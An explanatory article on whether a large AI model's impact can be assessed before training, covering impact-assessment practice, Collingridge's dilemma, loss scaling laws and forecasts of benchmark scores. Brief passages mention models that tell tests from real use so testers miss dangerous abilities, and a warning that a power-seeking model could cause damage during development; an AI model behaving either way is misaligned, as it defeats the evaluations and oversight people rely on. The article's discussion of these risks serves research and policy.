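# Can the impact of an AI model be assessed before it is trained?

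## Impact assessments and what they assume can be foreseen

An impact assessment is a structured account of a project's likely effects on people and the environment, completed before anyone decides whether the project goes ahead. Governments have asked for such assessments of dams, motorways and power stations for about half a century. Lawmakers and AI companies now want something similar for large AI models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before building a dam, engineers can calculate how high the water will rise. AI developers can also work out some of a model's properties in advance, but they learn others only once training is under way, and a few only after the public starts using the model.

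A case from 2026 illustrates the difficulty. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities, and the company reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before opening an early version to its staff on 24 February. Testing revealed a large improvement in the model's ability to find unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs that exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic decided not to put the model on general sale and offered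 it only to partner organisations that maintain important software.

Anyone writing an impact assessment before training began would have wanted to know that the model would be able to break into browsers. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the training plan would not have mentioned it. A commentator's essay, *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), suggests instead that the ability came mostly from explicit reinforcement learning (training by reward), rather than from a research breakthrough or a larger first stage of training. If the essay is right, an assessor could have foreseen the ability from the plan. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, also measured a step up over earlier models, but models were already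 improving fast. Two years before, the best ones could barely complete beginners' tasks. The direction was therefore foreseeable, but the size and timing of the jump were harder to predict.

### What an impact assessment is

The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), the field's professional body, defines impact assessment on its *General information* page as the process of identifying "the future consequences of a current or proposed action". An introductory IAIA leaflet defines an impact as the difference between the world with the action and the world without it. The world without the action is hard to estimate for AI. Other developers' models were also getting better at cyberattack, so some of Mythos Preview's effects would have happened anyway, only later, and an assessor has to judge how many.

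Environmental impact assessment is the oldest of the three kinds relevant here; the United States has required it for major federal projects since 1970. IAIA's *Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice* include identifying, predicting and mitigating a proposal's effects before the major decisions are made. A data-protection impact assessment covers a planned use of personal data. European Union law requires one before the processing starts if the use is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. An algorithmic impact assessment covers software that makes or informs decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a visa. Canadian federal departments, for example, fill in a scored questionnaire before they put such a system into service.

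All of these assessments start from a description of the project, whether that is the route of a road, the data and the purpose, or the decision that software will take over. A general-purpose model has no comparable description, because its developer chooses what goes into it but users find most of its purposes.

### From training inputs to effects

An assessor of an AI model has to predict its loss from the training inputs, its abilities from the loss, its uses from the abilities, and its effects from the uses.

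The inputs are the training data, the model's size (its number of parameters, or adjustable values) and the compute. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. For a text of N pieces,

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that really came next. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 (in natural logarithms). At one tenth the loss would be 2.30, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Lower is better.

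A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or another score, to model size, data or compute. The simplest form is L = a · C⁻ᵇ, where L is loss, C is compute, and the developer estimates a and b from smaller models. This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11%, because 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ is about 0.89.

An ability (or capability) is something the model can do when a competent person prompts, equips or fine-tunes it, whether or not the developer intended it. Abilities are usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models.

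| Link | What the assessor needs to know | Position before training |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Data, model size, compute | Known, because the developer chooses them |
| Loss | Average prediction error of the finished model | Open to forecast from smaller models |
| Abilities | What the model can do at its best | In doubt: good forecasts for some tasks, none for others |
| Uses | Who will do what with the model | In doubt, and dependent on abilities, price and access |
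| Effects | Who gains, who suffers, by how much | In doubt, except for the physical effects of training |

The exception in the last row follows a general pattern. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, argues that people can foresee the harms of a brand-new technology quite well when those harms travel through familiar flows of energy and material, since a pollutant's chemistry is the same whether the factory is new or old. Similarly, the compute planned for a training run gives a fair idea of its electricity demand, and so of part of its environmental impact, before training starts. The article ranks technologies that create general capabilities with a wide range of uses among the hardest to manage, because their risks depend on how people respond to them. It names artificial intelligence as one example of a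 technology too diffuse to bound. An environmental engineer would therefore find part of a model's impact assessment routine, but the same methods would help much less with the rest.

### The stages of a model's life

At the planning stage, the developer decides on the inputs and may train small models to fit scaling laws, but the model itself does not exist yet, so nobody can test it. Pretraining comes next. It is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. During pretraining, developers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, which evaluators can test.

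Post-training is all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. It shapes both how the model behaves and what it can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that since January 2025 capability improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. An assessor who knew only the pretraining plan would therefore miss a growing share of what determines the finished model's capabilities.

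The company's own staff then begin to use the model, before any release or without one. For Mythos Preview, this internal deployment began six weeks before the public heard of the model. The findings that Carlini and colleagues report come from the month before the announcement, when staff were already using an early version. Release can mean access for a few partners, a paid service for everyone, or publication of the weights (the model's parameter values), which the developer can never take back. The developer then updates the model with more post-training, new tools, and new versions under the same name. Each update can change the abilities that an earlier assessment described.

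### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), with nuclear power and the car in mind. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument. In a technology's early stages, society can still steer it but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Firms, workers and customers have by then adapted to the technology as it is.

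Collingridge also asked which technologies are worst in this respect, comparing cases such as nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. The warning signs were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Training a leading AI model has at least the last two. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the work requires data centres full of specialised chips.

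Collingridge did not intend the dilemma to seem hopeless, though it has that reputation. As Genus and Stirling stress, the remedies in his book rely less on better prediction than on making decisions that are easy to correct. They include keeping several options open, preferring low fixed costs when nobody knows what a mistake will cost to repair, and continuing to monitor. Later experience is also more encouraging. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the clearest case of the dilemma, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civilian reactors among the successes, because operators built many layers of protection into a small number of sites even though they could never calculate the risk exactly. This applies only partly to AI. As with reactors, the leading models are concentrated in a few places, since only a few companies train them, but a model is a file and can be copied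 many times.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

For AI models, the question took its present form in 2022, when Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can closely predict a large model's loss but not its specific abilities. Their standard example is arithmetic. OpenAI had trained its model GPT-3 in a range of sizes, and the results on three-digit addition were as follows:

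| Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | Under 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

The loss fell smoothly over the same range. A sudden improvement on one task is compatible with this because any single task is a tiny part of what a language model learns to predict. If one of a thousand equally weighted tasks jumps from 0 to 80%, the average rises by 0.08 percentage points. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

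Other models showed similar jumps. DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% on a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge at every size below 6 billion parameters, when guessing would earn 25%, and reached 60% at 280 billion. A series of Google models made very little progress on programming problems over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% to 13% when their size doubled. The arithmetic figures are imperfect evidence of suddenness. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so they don't show how steep the climb was, and the 8% score at the smaller size already hinted at the ability. Whether such jumps are real or a product of the scoring is a separate dispute.

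Ganguli and colleagues also ran an experiment on a different obstacle, which is that evaluators test only for what occurs to them. Using a dataset of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they asked language models to predict who would reoffend, a task they think no language model should perform. Larger models were more accurate. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63% accuracy, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts use. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Nobody had built the model for this purpose, so even an accurate forecast of its loss would have given an assessor no particular reason to consider its use in courts.

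Scaling laws make a large training run a safer investment because they predict average performance, and a search product can make money even if results improve for only some queries. Harm, however, tends to come from particular abilities. The same forecast can therefore be good enough to justify the spending but too coarse to predict which abilities the model will have.

### Too early or too late

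Sceptics conclude that an assessment before training is guesswork. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, writes that a laboratory investing in a new and larger model is "buying a mystery box". It can be confident of getting valuable abilities and can say little about which ones, or about the preparations they will call for. GPT-3 is the main exhibit. Its developers appear to have learned only after training that it could pick up a practical task from a handful of examples. Users discovered months after release that it did better on hard problems when it wrote out its reasoning. Professional forecasters have fared badly as well: in a contest that began in 2021, with expert advice and prize money, the consensus forecast for 2024 fell to actual results within a year. (They were guessing at the progress of a whole field, though, which is harder than forecasting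 one model whose compute is known.)

Bowman's doubt also applies to models that have already been trained. The social harms and benefits of deploying them may still be "difficult or impossible to evaluate in advance", since no known test rules out a surprise like the one with GPT-3. If that is right, moving the assessment to a later stage would improve it but not fully solve the problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that environmental impact assessment has rarely guided decisions in the way its founders hoped, and has often become a procedural exercise. A developer could likewise file an assessment full of guesses, train the model and learn nothing from the assessment. However, Bowman made his judgement conditional on there being no significant progress in evaluating, interpreting and controlling models, and several methods for forecasting abilities have appeared since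 the essay.

The other side replies that an assessment after training comes too late, because by then the dangerous model already exists. A thief can copy the weights. Staff can give the model access to the company's own systems, which is why Anthropic held its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before widespread internal use. Bowman supports this side too, warning that a model that strategically sought power could do serious damage during development, even if it were never released. Tests on a finished model have also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability. And a company that has spent hundreds of millions on a model has a strong reason to find it acceptable.

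The latest evidence came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the American government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography to the first half of 2027. All this happened before any customer had used the models, which is what the "too late" camp fears. But the weaknesses had always existed, and testing the models after training and before release gave defenders time to act. The assessment came early enough to inform release, but after exposure to the risks of theft and internal use had begun.

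The two camps contradict each other less than they seem to, because one is talking about knowledge and the other about control. Collingridge would have agreed with both. They disagree about how good a forecast has to be before it can change a decision. A developer who can say only that the next model will probably write much better code can still decide, before training it, how heavily to guard its weights. A sceptic will answer that this was true of nearly every new model for years, including Mythos Preview, and that nobody can use a warning that fits every model to identify the one that matters. To do better, an assessor needs forecasts that differ from one planned model to the next, and the most precise of those are forecasts of the loss.

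## Forecasting the prediction loss of a planned model

In 2026 Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, registered a forecast of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters. The actual loss came within 0.2% of the forecast, which had used 300 times less compute than the training run, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's notes to a smaller model in the same series. An assessor can expect such precision for hardly anything else about a planned model. Even for loss, it requires careful work with small models and depends on the final run following the plan that the forecast assumed.

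### From small models to a large one

The developer begins with a scaling ladder, a series of small models that share the planned model's design and data. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes Marin's ladder, Delphi, which has twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. At every budget except the largest, Marin trained three models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the random elements of training. The spread in their losses shows how much a model's loss varies by chance.

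The developer must then tune each small model's hyperparameters, the settings the developer chooses and the model does not learn, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Bad settings give a model a higher loss than its size warrants, which distorts the curve. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) tries many configurations and keeps only the one with the lowest loss for each combination of model size and data. Such a search would take too much compute at full scale, so the developer uses a rule to set the large model's hyperparameters based on the small models'. Marin's recipe, for instance, uses a fixed formula to lower the learning rate for longer training runs.

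Next the developer picks a formula with a few unknown constants, and a program adjusts the constants until the formula matches the small models' losses as closely as possible. The developer then enters the planned model's size and amount of training data into the formula to get the forecast. Finally, the developer estimates an error range. One way is to refit the formula many times to random resamples of the ladder, but it is better to leave the largest ladder models out of the fit and see how well the formula predicts them.

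### The formula and a worked example

The most widely used formula comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted it to more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss of the finished model, in natural logarithms per token. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one.
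- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in training.
- E is a floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict how a text will go on.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this penalty is, and a sets how fast it shrinks as models grow.
- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss that comes from limited training data, with B and b playing the same parts.

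The constants in the original paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model of 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, the size penalty is 406.4/(7 × 10⁹)^0.34, or 0.18, and the data penalty is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹¹)^0.28, or 0.31. Adding both penalties to the floor, E, gives a loss of about 2.18. For a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data, the penalties fall to 0.08 and 0.16, and the loss falls to about 1.94.

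Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times the compute for a loss only 11% lower. A small percentage error in a loss forecast is therefore more serious than it looks. A forecast of no improvement would be off by just 13%, and at the larger size a 1% error in the loss is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of about 1.7. Marin's 0.2% error would be equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 11%.

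The larger model in the example is Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that loss falls as a power law when models grow. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the difference to Kaplan's use of the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for every model, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

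Chinchilla used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on the general-knowledge benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60%. An assessor therefore can't work out a model's loss from its planned compute alone, and has to ask how the developer will divide that compute between size and data.

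### Why the constants are out of date

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the constants. Without the original data, they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. The printed constants fitted these runs badly, for two reasons. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data penalty by about 13% for a dataset of ordinary size. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the original team later confirmed. Stopping early made the reported error range so narrow that some 600,000 training runs would have been needed to justify it.

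The new estimates were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) also reported a refit, which used 217 of the smaller runs and estimated E as 1.91. The table applies each set of constants to the two models above and to one ten times larger again.

| Constants | 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
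|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 2.18 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 2.15 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.17 | 1.97 | 1.89 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 2.19 | 2.02 | 1.95 |

The forecasts for the smallest model, which is close in scale to the experiments, agree to within 2%. For the largest model they differ by up to 8%, although all four rows are based on the same experiments. The original constants give the largest model a loss of 1.81, which is below the minimum that Besiroglu and colleagues estimate for a model of any size. None of these rows is suitable for forecasting a model planned today, because developers now have different data and methods and need constants from their own ladders.

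### GPT-4's advance predictions

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes predictions of GPT-4's results from much smaller models. To predict the loss, OpenAI fitted L = aCᵇ + c to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, where C is compute and c is the floor. It measured the loss on a large set of its internal code that was not in the training data. It chose loss because it tends to be less noisy than other measures. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run started but used none of the run's partial results, so it could have made the same forecast beforehand.

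The GPT-4 Technical Report describes the accuracy of its loss forecast as high and plots GPT-4's loss on the fitted line, but doesn't state the size of the error. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, data and compute, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's ability to write short Python programs, as measured by the HumanEval benchmark, using smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It found that the negative average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law in compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It registered its predictions before training ended, using only information from before training began. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and those for the other five did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell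 short of the prediction for the easiest group.

The method needs problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, so it can't forecast performance on problems that only the large model will solve. Excluding those problems matters because an assessor looking for new abilities would care about them most.

GPT-4 did far better than OpenAI's earlier models on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time, regardless of how the bet turned out. The task came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The earlier models had got worse at it as they grew, so anyone extending that trend would have forecast a decline for GPT-4. Van Adrichem and colleagues still find in 2026 that benchmark accuracy, unlike loss, does not vary predictably with scale.

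### Why small ladders fail

A ladder of very small models would take little compute, since a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor. But surveys had found scaling laws based on models below about 100 million parameters unreliable, and many researchers concluded that the laws only hold at larger sizes. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute the unreliability to poor tuning instead.

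One study fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million, varying the number of hyperparameter configurations tried at each size. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible, and with 16, none could be estimated reliably. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. It was accurate only with 256. Other choices mattered less. For example, six ways of counting a model's parameters all gave a reasonable law.

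Small models need so much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find a good configuration about 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. A badly tuned ladder will tend to overstate the loss of its smallest models most, which makes the curve look steeper than it is and the forecast loss for the large model too low.

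Even with good tuning, the curve can't safely be extended indefinitely. Lourie and colleagues found that the laws held when extrapolated by about a factor of ten, but they warn that extrapolating further compounds small errors. When they compared independent fits, each based on 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because their estimates of the floor E varied so much. Small models' losses are far above the floor, so they contain little information about where it is.

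The uncertainty can reverse a comparison between two designs. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a model within a steady range. The design with the lower loss at the tested sizes was predicted to keep its lead at larger sizes if both designs had the same loss floor, but to fall behind eventually if each had its own.

All of these models are tiny by commercial standards, so the figure of 256 configurations doesn't necessarily apply to a ladder that starts at several hundred million parameters. The finding still gives an assessor reason to ask the developer how many configurations it tried at the smallest sizes, and whether the best loss was still falling when it stopped searching.

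### How wide the error range should be

More than one curve can fit even a well-tuned ladder. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Hoffmann formula to four published ladders, including Delphi, using the standard program. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the ladder. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder, in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

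Those factors are differences in compute, and the curve is so flat that a large difference in compute produces a much smaller difference in loss. With Hoffmann's printed constants, a factor of 14 in compute near Chinchilla's size changes the loss by about 4%, which is still twenty times Marin's error of 0.2%. A forecast as accurate as Marin's probably depends partly on luck, or on choices that the ladder's data alone could not determine.

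An impact assessment can predict the loss a model will reach with the planned compute to within a fairly narrow range. But the same ladder and curve give a very wide range for how much compute can be used before the loss falls to the level at which we expect a dangerous ability.

The formula may also be slightly wrong. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that Hoffmann's formula described the original data well when they fitted it to all the runs. It did worse when they fitted it only to the smaller runs and tested it at 50 times the compute, and its predictions got worse as that gap grew. Their own formula, which also includes batch size (how much data the model processes before each adjustment of its weights), predicted better at up to 1,000 times the compute. They tested it only on models of at most 2 billion parameters.

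Conventional confidence intervals assume that the formula is right, so they tend to be too narrow beyond the range of the data, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show in a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*. A developer's record of forecasting its own larger models is better evidence of a forecast's likely error, provided that the record includes failed forecasts. Published successes such as GPT-4's may not be typical, since developers have little reason to publicize failures. Marin's successful forecast is stronger evidence because Marin registered it in advance and reported the error.

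### What breaks a forecast, and how to tell

Changing the training data is the most obvious danger. The floor E depends on the text, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on program code and 1.11 on mathematics exercises, so adding code to the mixture can lower the average loss without making the model better at anything. Lourie and colleagues add that models with equal loss have similar abilities only if they learned from the same data.

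It is unclear how much the training data changes the best design for a model. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that, for one compute budget, the best model size in Hoffmann's results is 40 billion parameters on one dataset and 73 billion on another. But the two figures come from different fitting methods. The method that produced the 73 billion figure gives about 67 billion on Hoffmann's main dataset, for a slightly larger budget, so most of the gap seems to come from the method.

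New architectures and better algorithms are harder to spot, because developers keep improving their methods between the fit and the final run. For example, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a ladder of eight model sizes, from 365 million to 36 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token). Engineers test each proposed change along the ladder, because the benefits of new ideas often shrink as compute grows. They then build the accepted changes into the next ladder.

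The gain from a better design can be expressed as the extra training compute the old design would need to match it. Developers call compute adjusted in this way effective compute. If a better method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, the same run has twice the effective compute, and by Hoffmann's constants a model with a loss of 1.94 would instead reach about 1.91. A forecast made before the improvement would therefore be about 0.03 too high.

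The planned model may also use a different ratio of data to size than the test models. Microsoft AI ran most of its architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but its main runs typically use 500 to 1,000. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* why a ladder with a single fixed ratio is a weak basis for forecasts. If data always grows in step with size, both penalties in the formula shrink together, so it is hard to separate their effects on the loss. This adds little error to the forecast if the planned model keeps the same ratio, but much more if it doesn't.

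An assessor can check most of these points by comparing the ladder's documents with the plan for the final run:

| Possible break | What to compare in the documents |
|---|---|
| Data | The mixture, the method of splitting text into tokens, the text used to measure loss, and any plan to repeat data |
| Architecture | The model family, and whether "parameters" means all of them or only the active ones |
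| Algorithms | The date of the fit and the changes accepted since then |
| Size and data | The range of tokens per parameter in the ladder and the planned ratio |
| Tuning | The number of configurations at each size, and the rule for setting the final run's hyperparameters |

A run can also depart from its plan after it has started. Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model with largely the same recipe as a smaller one, but had to change the recipe when the loss became unstable after 70,000 to 80,000 training steps. A forecast helps developers catch such problems. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma et al., 2026), for example, uses departures from the expected training curve as an early sign of a problem. A developer who changes the recipe during a run should record the change and make a new forecast, because the old one was based on the original recipe.

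Marin publishes its architecture, data mixture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, so an outsider can make the comparison. When a company keeps these details secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, an external assessor has to ask for a dated forecast with an error range and a list of everything that has changed since the fit.

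## Forecasting scores on named tasks

A loss of 1.94 means little outside the laboratory that measured it. An assessor wants to know how a planned model will score on a particular test, such as whether it will solve half of a set of school maths problems or nearly all of them. Developers have three main ways to forecast such a score. They can forecast the loss and convert it into a score, fit a curve from compute directly to score, or compare the planned model with existing ones. Good forecasts from small models are off by about two percentage points on average, but that accuracy holds only on common benchmarks and for models a few times larger than those used to make the forecast.

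### From compute to loss to score

The two-step method starts with a loss forecast from a scaling ladder. Often developers use the loss on the benchmark's own correct answers instead of the loss on general text. They then plot every ladder model's score against its loss and fit a second curve. A straight line is the simplest choice. The usual alternative is the S-shaped logistic curve:

score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

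- L is the loss.
- b is the score that guessing would earn.
- a is the distance from b to the highest score the models can reach.
- L₀ is the loss at which a model is halfway up the curve.
- k sets how steep the climb is.

The developer puts the planned model's forecast loss into this formula to get a forecast score. Using loss as an intermediate step lets developers combine results from dissimilar models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which models with the same loss tended to get the same score, even if they differed in size and in how much text they were trained on.

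Meta forecast scores for its Llama 3 models in this way, and in 2024 Bhagia and colleagues turned the method into a step-by-step procedure, using a ladder of small models that needs little compute compared with the target model. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that this ladder gave strong fits on multiple-choice tests, where the option the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. The method is harder to apply when the model has to write a program or a free answer, because it isn't obvious which loss to use for the middle step.

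The conversion can also magnify a small error in the loss. For example, on a test with four answer options, b is 25% and a is 75%. If k = 10, the score changes by 1.9 percentage points for every 0.01 of loss at the curve's steepest point. If the developer forecasts a loss of 2.02 around that point and the model reaches 2.00, the loss forecast is off by only 1%, but the score forecast is almost 4 points too low. Near the top or bottom of the curve, the same error barely affects the score forecast. Any mistake in the second curve adds further error.

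Krajewski and colleagues tested the two-step method on their own models. They fitted the curves to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and forecast the scores of larger models. The average error was 4.4 points with a straight line and 4.7 with a logistic curve, compared with 1.5 for the team's own one-step formula. This comparison probably covers only five multiple-choice tests. The paper presents the figures as averages over all its benchmarks, but the one-step figure matches the average for just those five in the detailed results. The team also had an interest in the outcome, since it recommends the one-step formula.

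### Straight from compute to score

The rival formula leaves out the loss:

−ln Q = A/Cᵃ

Q is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, C is compute, and A and a are constants that the developer fits separately for each benchmark. On a multiple-choice test guessing already earns something, so the developer first rescales the score, with chance as 0 and a perfect result as 1:

Q = (score − chance)/(1 − chance)

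Suppose a test has four options, and ladder models score 55% with 10²¹ FLOP and 70% with 10²² FLOP. The rescaled scores are 0.40 and 0.60, and their negative logarithms are 0.92 and 0.51. Ten times the compute multiplied the negative logarithm by 0.56. Another factor of ten would reduce it to 0.28, or a rescaled score of 0.75 and an actual score of 81%. A real fit uses dozens of models, because two points would always lie exactly on the curve.

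Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, made 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and about 350 billion tokens. The main data mixture was 75% web text, 15% program code and 10% mathematics. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks, fitted the formula to the smaller runs and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 points, but it varied a good deal between benchmarks:

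| Benchmark | What it tests | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 0.7 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 1.7 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia, answered without options | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a description goes on | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | School maths word problems | 5.6 |

An error of a given size is also larger relative to the score when scores are low. On LBPP, a harder programming test, the forecasts were off by 1.5 points, which was 13% of the actual scores because the models solved so few problems.

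The team compared its formula with a more flexible one that has six constants and allows the curve to bend once. The flexible formula was off by 2.5 points on average. Each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the simple one's main advantages are that it has fewer constants and makes fewer large errors. A longer version of the simple formula treats model size and data separately, as Hoffmann's does for the loss, and was off by 1.8 points on runs the team had held back. Another version forecasts how often a model solves a programming problem when it gets several attempts, with an average error of 2.8 points. An assessor may need that number more than the score for a single attempt, since a person misusing a model can run it again.

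The one-step method needs the same ladder as the two-step method and about as much compute, though the developer has to record only scores and can include tests with open-ended answers. However, it has stricter requirements for the runs in the ladder. Krajewski and colleagues excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores are noisy. They also found that forecasts became reliable only once the ladder passed a certain amount of compute, which varied by task.

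The constants are also specific to one data mixture. When the team trained models on C4, which is web text without the added code and mathematics, the models performed at chance on the programming and maths tests, and scores rose more than 10 points above chance on only eight of the twelve benchmarks. The team used a single model design and training recipe, tested models straight after pretraining, and reported average errors but no range for individual forecasts.

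### Comparison with models that already exist

Few people outside the large companies can afford to train a ladder of models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto fitted their curves to models that other people had trained. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. (A family is a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes.) The scores largely rose and fell together. Three underlying measures accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, which resembles an average over all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80%.

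The method uses two equations. The first links a new task to the three measures, S, with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·S + c)))

The weights w and the constant c are the same for every family. The second equation links the measures to compute:

S = θ · log C + v

Here θ and v differ between families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. Ten times the compute raised the first measure by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family but by only 0.13 in the OPT family. A curve that relates compute directly to scores therefore works badly across families.

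Ruan and colleagues fitted the first equation to 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, and tested it on 30 larger ones. They chose four tasks on which earlier researchers had seen sudden jumps, and for the two arithmetic tasks they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute to make the forecast harder. The table gives the typical error, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error in the paper:

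| Task | Forecast from the three measures | Forecast from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 points | 11 points |
| Questions in Persian | 6 points | 14 points |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 11 points | 25 points |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 10 points | 35 points |

Errors of 6 to 11 points are much larger than Krajewski's 2, but these tasks are harder to forecast and the models came from many developers. The team also published its fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The curves still predicted scores well. The team applied the same method to agents, which act over many steps. The method takes little compute because it requires no new training, and 10 to 20 well-chosen models give nearly the same curves as the full set.

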